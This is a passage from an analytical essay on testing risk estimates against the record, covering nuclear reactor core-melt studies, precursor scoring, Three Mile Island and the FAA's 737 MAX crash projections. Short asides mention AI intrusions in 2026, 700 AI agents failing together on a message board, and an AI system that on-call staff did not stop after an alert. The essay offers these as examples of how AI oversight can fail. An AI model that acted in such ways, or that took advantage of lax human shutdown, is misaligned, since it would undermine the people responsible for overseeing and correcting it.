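Three accidents in 14,500 reactor-years is about 1 in 4,800 per reactor-year, roughly four times the study's rate of 1 in 20,000. A standard 95% interval runs from about 1 in 23,000 to 1 in 1,700, which just includes the study's rate. The record therefore counts against 1 in 20,000 as a precise figure for the world's reactors, but it is quite compatible with the study's upper bound. The industry's suggested correction fits the record much worse, because a core-melt rate 12 times lower than the study's would have given about a 1 in 28,000 chance of three or more accidents.

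The last row of the table exaggerates the evidence because one tsunami disabled the cooling of all three Fukushima reactors. Their failures were not independent, and neither were OpenAI's 700 agents on one message board. Fukushima counts as one accident when testing the accident rate, but an estimate of total damage has to include all the cores. Multiplying a figure for one reactor by the number of reactors at a site does not show that they can fail together.

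Chernobyl is also a doubtful entry, because its reactor was a Soviet design that Rasmussen's team never analysed, so the accident is not evidence that they were wrong about American reactors. Leaving it out raises the chance to 16%, or slightly less after subtracting the years that other reactors of its type ran. Fukushima is harder to exclude, because its reactors were boiling-water reactors like the one at Peach Bottom. But the danger from a tsunami depends on the site, and the study had assessed floods and earthquakes for American sites.

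Ending the count in 2011 also matters because an accident had just happened. If about 400 reactors have run for the 15 years since then without another accident, they add 6,000 reactor-years, and the chance of three or more accidents at the study's rate rises from 4% to about 8.5%. I think the estimate was probably too low for the world's reactors, perhaps by a factor of a few, whereas NASA's managers were wrong about the Shuttle by a factor of more than 1,000.

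### Scoring near-failures

Checking a core-melt estimate by waiting for meltdowns is slow and expensive. The Lewis panel recommended applying the study's methods to precursors as they occurred, and the NRC ordered such a programme in June 1979, after the Three Mile Island accident. Minarick and Kukielka (1982) reported the first results in *Precursors to Potential Severe Core Damage Accidents*. They screened about 19,400 reports of unusual events at American reactors from 1969 to 1979, examined 529 closely and identified 169 precursors.

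Each precursor's score is the conditional probability that it would have led to severe core damage. If an initial failure such as a leak occurred, the analyst takes the observed system failures as given and uses an event tree to calculate the probability that the remaining systems would have failed too. If a safety system was broken but not needed at the time, the analyst also includes the probability that it would have been needed.

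Suppose an emergency pump is out of order for a tenth of a year, a leak that needs it occurs once in ten years, and the backup fails one time in 100. The score is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.01, or 1 in 10,000. If c_i is the score of precursor i and T is the number of reactor-years observed, the estimated frequency of core damage is

(c₁ + c₂ + … + c_k)/T.

Counting the precursors to core melts gets much more information from the operating record than counting melts alone. At a rate of 1 in 20,000 per reactor-year, the roughly 400 reactor-years before Three Mile Island should have produced 0.02 core melts, so even a rate ten times higher would probably have gone unnoticed. But if every core melt first passes through a stage that has a 1 in 100 chance of ending in a melt, that stage should have occurred about twice. A melt rate ten times higher would have produced it about 20 times, which an analyst could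 hardly miss.

Minarick and Kukielka estimated 1.7 to 4.5 cases of severe core damage per 1,000 reactor-years, which is 34 to 90 times the study's core-melt rate. The comparison is rough because a core can suffer severe damage without melting. Three Mile Island, the Browns Ferry fire and a loss of instruments at the Rancho Seco plant in California accounted for most of the total, with Three Mile Island contributing about half. Without it, the other precursors would still have implied a rate roughly 17 to 45 times the study's, and the two largest of them happened before the Three Mile Island accident in March 1979.

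Many of the failure rates calculated from the event reports agreed with the study's to within a factor of ten. The total differed much more. This may be because the three dominant events were a fire, a loss of instruments and an operator's mistake, each of which can disable several safeguards at once. A model can therefore be fairly accurate about individual parts and still be wrong about how often they fail together. Human error contributed to about 38% of the 52 most significant precursors.

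The scores are only partly outcome-based, since the probability of the steps that didn't happen still comes from a model. The preface to the report warned that the estimate might be too low by a factor of two or three, or too high by a factor of 10 or even 100. The NRC later described the report as controversial because its estimate was so high. Over 14,500 reactor-years, that estimate would imply 25 to 65 accidents instead of the three observed. The comparison is a little unfair because the estimate was for American plants before the safety changes that followed Three Mile Island, but the precursor method seems to have overestimated the danger by more than the study had underestimated it. The next report, *Precursors to potential severe core damage accidents*, covers 58 events from 1980 and 1981 and uses a method revised in response to comments.

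Precursor analysis also needs a model of how accidents develop. The AI intrusions of 2026 may be precursors, but to score them, an analyst would have to specify the remaining steps to a catastrophe and estimate the probability of each. Touzet and colleagues propose adapting event and fault trees to AI. They acknowledge that an AI model is not an assembly of parts that people designed and understand separately, so an analyst can't look up failure rates for its components as Rasmussen's team did for pumps.

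### Eighteen months' warning

The best-known precursor to Three Mile Island happened on 24 September 1977 at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio. Derivan's *TMI Operators Took Actions They Were Trained to Take* gives an account by the shift supervisor on duty that day. The reactor lost the water supply that carried away its heat, and a relief valve opened to release the rising pressure. The valve stuck open, and cooling water escaped.

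The water level in the pressurizer, a tank that controls the pressure, rose even though the reactor was losing water. The operators relied on this misleading level and wrongly interfered with the emergency injection of water. About 20 minutes after the valve stuck, they closed a second valve and stopped the leak. The reactor had been running at only 9% of full power, and nobody was hurt.

The President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island found that several people had understood the danger before the accident. An engineer at Babcock & Wilcox, which made the reactors at both plants, wrote in an internal memo that if the reactor had been at full power, it was "quite possible, perhaps probable" that the core would have been uncovered. An NRC official pointed out in January 1978 that operators were likely to make this mistake. An engineer at the Tennessee Valley Authority, a public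 power company, analysed the misleading water level and sent his work to both the manufacturer and the regulator. Neither the manufacturer nor the regulator told the companies operating the reactors what to do.

On 28 March 1979, a relief valve stuck open at Three Mile Island, and an indicator light showed only that the signal to close it had been sent. The emergency pumps started automatically, but the operators saw the water level rising and cut the flow from 1,000 gallons a minute to less than 100. The leak lasted more than two hours. The Commission concluded that even with the valve open, the core would have survived if the operators had left the pumps alone. It estimated that the accident would cost $1 billion to $1.86 billion if the plant could be repaired.

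Davis-Besse also shows that a score needs careful interpretation. Minarick and Kukielka scored each event under the conditions in which it happened, so an analyst who gave full credit for the reactor's low power could have given Davis-Besse a reassuring score. In the memo, the engineer asked the more useful question of what the same mistake would do in a reactor at full power. Even without a score, it was clear that operators needed to be told to leave the emergency pumps running, and the manufacturer and the regulator had 18 months to tell them.

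### What the study had already found

In its defense, the Reactor Safety Study had identified this kind of accident. It calculated that small leaks were much more likely than the large pipe breaks the NRC concentrated on, and that they could have equally severe consequences. The President's Commission concluded that, on the study's figures, an accident like Three Mile Island should have been expected within the 400 reactor-years that American plants had run. The Commission presumably meant a small leak of this kind, which would normally end without serious damage if the emergency cooling worked. It can't have meant a core melt, because the study's rate implies only a 2% chance of one in that time.

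The Lewis panel had made much the same complaint six months before the accident. It noted that the study had found small leaks, human errors and routine disturbances to be important sources of risk, but that neither the NRC's research nor its regulation adequately reflected this. The study was therefore better at ranking dangers than at estimating their total frequency. Errors that affect all the estimates similarly can leave the ranking unchanged, and in this case the ranking was also what the regulator most needed.

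Three Mile Island supported another of the study's findings, that a badly damaged core doesn't always cause a public disaster. The Commission estimated that 13 to 17 curies of radioactive iodine escaped, while millions of curies stayed inside the plant. One accident isn't enough to confirm how often containment would hold, and Chernobyl and Fukushima released far more.

The NRC kept revising its models. In April 1989 it published a draft of a successor study covering five American plants, which it said updated and improved on the original. This time it commissioned a peer review of the methods and conclusions. Checking the new figures against actual core melts will take a long time. At a rate of 1 in 20,000 per reactor-year, a country with 100 reactors would have one core melt every 200 years on average, so most of the evidence until then has to come from precursors.

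## The Boeing 737 MAX

Nuclear regulators mostly have to learn from precursors, but the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which certifies American aircraft, had a full accident to study. On 29 October 2018 a nearly new Boeing 737 MAX flown by Lion Air crashed off Indonesia, killing all 189 people on board. Five weeks later, the FAA calculated that the fault behind the crash could cause about 15 more fatal crashes over the fleet's life if it wasn't fixed. The FAA let the MAX keep flying while Boeing worked on a fix, and in March 2019 a second MAX crashed, killing 157 people.

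### The crew as a safeguard

The MAX has larger engines than earlier 737s, and they tend to push its nose up when it is already high. Boeing added a software function called MCAS (Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System) to counter this. When a sensor indicated too steep an angle between the wings and the oncoming air, MCAS moved the stabiliser on the tail to push the nose down. Pilots could reverse the movement with a switch, but if the indicated angle stayed high, MCAS acted again five seconds later. According to the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *Aircraft Certification Reform and Accountability Act Fact Sheet* (2020), MCAS relied on only one of the MAX's two angle sensors. A single faulty sensor could therefore make MCAS push the nose down repeatedly.

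In *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019), the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) examined how Boeing had rated this danger. Manufacturers class failures as minor, major, hazardous or catastrophic, and a higher class brings stricter requirements for equipment, procedures and training. Boeing classed unintended MCAS activation in normal flight as "major". It assumed that pilots would notice the movement, correct it at once and, if it continued, follow the standard procedure for a runaway stabiliser, which includes switching off the electric trim. These assumptions were consistent with FAA guidance, and Boeing used them for all its aircraft.

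Boeing had pilots test the failure in a simulator, but its engineers only moved the stabiliser as MCAS would and did not simulate a faulty sensor. A faulty sensor also shakes the captain's control column, as if the aircraft were about to stall, and sets off warnings that the speed and altitude readings disagree. Boeing's test pilots therefore had to diagnose only the stabiliser movement, without the other warnings that the Lion Air crew faced at the same time.

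Boeing also had a result that contradicted its assumption. *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), written by the Democratic staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, describes a simulator session in late 2012 in which a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to react to a runaway stabiliser and called the outcome catastrophic. In its guidance, the FAA expects pilots to react within four seconds. Boeing noted the slow reaction in at least six internal documents but has found no record of telling the FAA. The result was a good reason to test more pilots, although one slow reaction can't establish a failure rate.

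Boeing's assumption that pilots would correct the fault also gave it less reason to design the aircraft to prevent it. Satcom Guru's *Flawed Assumptions Pave Path to Disaster* (2019), a specialist blog post, argues that a "hazardous" rating would have led Boeing to use the flight control computer's existing second processor as a check on the first.

### A function that outgrew its assessment

Boeing later extended MCAS to lower speeds and revised it in March 2016. Satcom Guru writes that Boeing had assumed MCAS would never move the stabiliser more than 0.6 units, a movement pilots could counter with the control column alone. In December 2018, Boeing told the FAA that its hazard table still gave the preliminary limits instead of those in the certified design. According to the House committee, Boeing had also analysed single and multiple failures before the redesign and had not repeated the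 analysis.

The NTSB reports that pilots re-evaluated the hazards in a simulator after the March 2016 change, and that Boeing kept the same hazard classification. Both accounts can be true, because a simulator check is only part of a safety assessment. But the check still depended on the earlier assumption about how pilots would respond.

Boeing had also judged that repeated activations would be no worse than a single one. On the Lion Air flight, MCAS pushed the nose down more than 20 times in about six minutes, and the crew did not fully counter the last few pushes. If a crew had a 95% chance of fully correcting each push, independently of the others, it would have only a 36% chance of correcting 20 in a row.

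### Fifteen more crashes

The FAA made its calculation with its Transport Airplane Risk Assessment Methodology, or TARAM. The National Academies' *Overview of TARAM* describes this as a way to put a number on the risk when a safety problem appears in aircraft already in service. In simplified form,

expected crashes = N · T · f · c,

where N is the number of aircraft, T is the years each one flies, f is the number of sensor faults per aircraft per year, and c is the share of crews that fail to respond properly. The FAA's *TARAM Handbook* calls f the frequency of occurrence and c a conditional probability. It also lists the number of people exposed and the share of them who would die, which turn crashes into deaths.

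The House committee reports that the FAA based its estimate on 4,800 aircraft, a 30-year aircraft life and a crew failure rate of one in 100. Marco News' *FAA had predicted Boeing 737 Max would have 15 more fatal crashes* (2019) gives the exact result as 15.4 crashes, but says the estimate used an aircraft life of about 45 years. The FAA's worksheet, printed in a hearing record by the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure (2020), puts the expected deaths at 2,920.9, or about 190 per crash, counting five people on the ground for every 100 on board.

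If one crew in 100 fails, 15.4 crashes imply about 1,540 sensor faults over the fleet's life. With a 30-year life, f is then 15.4/(4,800 × 30 × 0.01), or about one fault per aircraft every 94 years. With 45 years, it is about one every 140 years. (This assumes that the FAA's calculation included no other conditional probability.)

The House committee translates the result into one fatal crash every two years, a rate that applies only to the full fleet of 4,800 aircraft. At the same risk per aircraft, the 387 in service by March 2019 would have one crash about every 24 years. Most of the projected crashes that later shocked Congress therefore involved aircraft that Boeing had not yet built.

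### Why the MAX kept flying

Before it finished the calculation on 3 December, the FAA had already decided that Boeing must change the design and had issued an emergency directive on 7 November. The directive told pilots to treat the fault as a runaway stabiliser, switch off the electric trim and leave it off. It did not name MCAS, because the FAA thought a name that was not in the manuals might confuse pilots in an emergency. In written answers in the hearing record, the FAA describes the calculation as one input to a review board's decision.

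The FAA expected the fix by July 2019, so it had to decide whether the MAX could fly safely until then. The table shows the risk at different crew failure rates, based on the 30-year figures and assuming an average of 400 aircraft flew for eight months (about 267 aircraft-years).

| Crews that fail | Expected crashes over the fleet's life, without a fix | Chance of a crash before the fix |
|---|---|---|
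| 1 in 100 (FAA's assumption) | 15 | 3% |
| 1 in 10 | 154 | 25% |
| 1 in 2 | 770 | 76% |

An FAA representative said such analyses often overstate the danger, according to the Washington Examiner's *‘Clear from the beginning’*. Ali Bahrami, the agency's head of safety, told the committee's staff that "pilots are part of the system". In February 2019, he and other FAA officials told the committee's leaders that the Lion Air crash was a "one-off". Between the two crashes, Boeing delivered nearly 150 more 737 MAX aircraft.

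### The second crash

On 10 March 2019, a sensor failed on an Ethiopian Airlines MAX just after take-off. MCAS pushed the nose down twice, and each time the captain responded with the trim switches. The crew then discussed the cutout switches that the directive had told pilots to use, and flight data suggest they used them. But the stabiliser was still out of position, so the pilots had to keep pulling on the control column to hold the nose up. About half a minute before impact, the electric trim was apparently on again. MCAS acted once more, and the aircraft dived. The crew had identified the right procedure and still lost the aircraft, so dividing crews into those who respond and those who don't was too simple.

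The FAA announced the next day that the MAX could keep flying. Regulators in China, Britain, Germany and other countries grounded it, but on the evening of 12 March the FAA still saw "no basis to order grounding the aircraft". According to a statement in Fox Business' *Boeing 737 allowed to fly after first deadly crash despite FAA concerns*, the FAA completed another TARAM calculation that day and analysed satellite data overnight. It grounded the MAX on 13 March.

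Investigators could now roughly check the December calculation against the fleet's record. If Boeing delivered aircraft at a steady rate within each period, the fleet had accumulated roughly 290 aircraft-years by the grounding. The FAA's figures imply two or three sensor faults in that time, and the accident reports describe two. The estimate of how often sensors fail therefore looks about right, though two faults are too few to confirm it.

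The assumption about crews fits the evidence much less well. Three crews are known to have faced the fault, and two of them crashed. The third had flown the Lion Air aircraft on its previous flight, with the same faulty sensor. After several nose-down pushes, that captain switched off the electric trim, turned it on again, saw the problem return and switched it off for good. If only one crew in 100 fails, the chance of at least two failures among three crews is about 1 in 3,400. Other crews may have handled the fault without it becoming known, and only the Ethiopian crew flew after the directive. But these factors would need to have a very large effect to make the assumption plausible.

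### A wrong estimate or a wrong decision?

Peter DeFazio, who chaired the House committee, thought the FAA's estimate was alarming enough that the agency should have grounded the aircraft. AIN's *FAA Projected MCAS Could Cause 15 More Max Crashes* (2019) quotes him saying that the agency "rolled the dice" with the public's safety. He also said that similar analyses of other aircraft had predicted ten or fewer fatal accidents.

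That comparison is weaker than it sounds, because a larger fleet will have more crashes at the same risk per aircraft. The total of 15 was a reason to require a fix, which the FAA had already done, but less clearly a reason to stop flights for eight months. Still, the FAA's own figures imply a 3% chance of a crash before the fix, or about five expected deaths. I don't think that risk was obviously acceptable when the FAA could have grounded the aircraft.

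The other reading is that the assumption about crews made the risk before the fix look tolerable. DeFazio called the calculation "correct", but he also called its assumption that 99 crews in 100 would react within ten seconds "tragically wrong". If that assumption was wrong, the calculation understated the risk. The backtest, the 2012 simulator session and the warnings missing from Boeing's tests also suggest that it did. If the FAA had believed that one crew in ten would fail, it would have estimated a 25% chance of another crash within months and would presumably have grounded the MAX.

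I find the second reading more convincing, but it doesn't excuse the FAA. The agency did not have Boeing's 2012 result, but it knew that one of the two Lion Air crews had failed. If only one crew in 100 fails, the chance of seeing a failure in two crews is about 2%. The FAA could keep its assumption only by supposing that the directive had made crews much less likely to fail, and it could have tested this. By the rule of three, showing that fewer than one crew in 100 fails takes about 300 crews without a failure. But if the true rate was one in ten, a simulator test with only 30 airline crews would have had a 96% chance of producing at least one failure. Crews in a simulator expect trouble, so even this test would probably have underestimated the failure rate.

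The FAA also had time to reconsider. On 17 December, Boeing told the agency that the failure analysis predated the redesign, and the review board discussed the risk calculation again on 6 February. A draft FAA review that month found that Boeing had broken no rules, a finding that did not address whether crews would cope.

The weakness extended beyond the MAX. A joint study by the FAA and industry warned in 2002 that engineers had no method for estimating the probability of human error with a particular design. In a 2022 review prompted by the MAX calculation, the National Academies noted a lack of data for TARAM's conditional probabilities, which include the share of crews that fail. The FAA declined to discuss the MAX calculation with the reviewers, according to The Columbian's *Independent report recommends changes after FAA’s faulty 737 MAX risk assessment*. AI developers make a similar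 assumption when they rely on staff to stop a system after an alert. In June 2026, OpenAI's on-call staff did not stop a system after an alert.

### Conditions for return

The FAA spent 20 months reviewing the flight control system before it let the MAX return to service. Its summary of the review lists as separate safety issues MCAS's use of one sensor, its repeated commands, how far it could move the stabiliser, and how crews recognised and responded to a fault. The FAA required new flight control software, new display software, changes to the stabiliser wiring and revised crew procedures. Airlines also had to test the sensor system and make a readiness flight with each aircraft. This time the FAA handled all approvals of the software update itself instead of delegating some to Boeing.

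In September 2019, the NTSB recommended that manufacturers of large aircraft consider every warning that could accompany a fault whenever they assume that pilots will respond to it promptly and correctly. It also asked the FAA to develop validated methods for checking such assumptions.

The time needed for the fix was also uncertain. In November 2018, a Boeing official told American Airlines pilots that it might take about six weeks. If the MAX had kept flying until the date it actually returned to service, even 400 aircraft would have accumulated nearly 800 aircraft-years before the fix, about three times the exposure in the eight-month calculation. Part of that delay came from the wider review after the second crash, so the fix might have come sooner without it.
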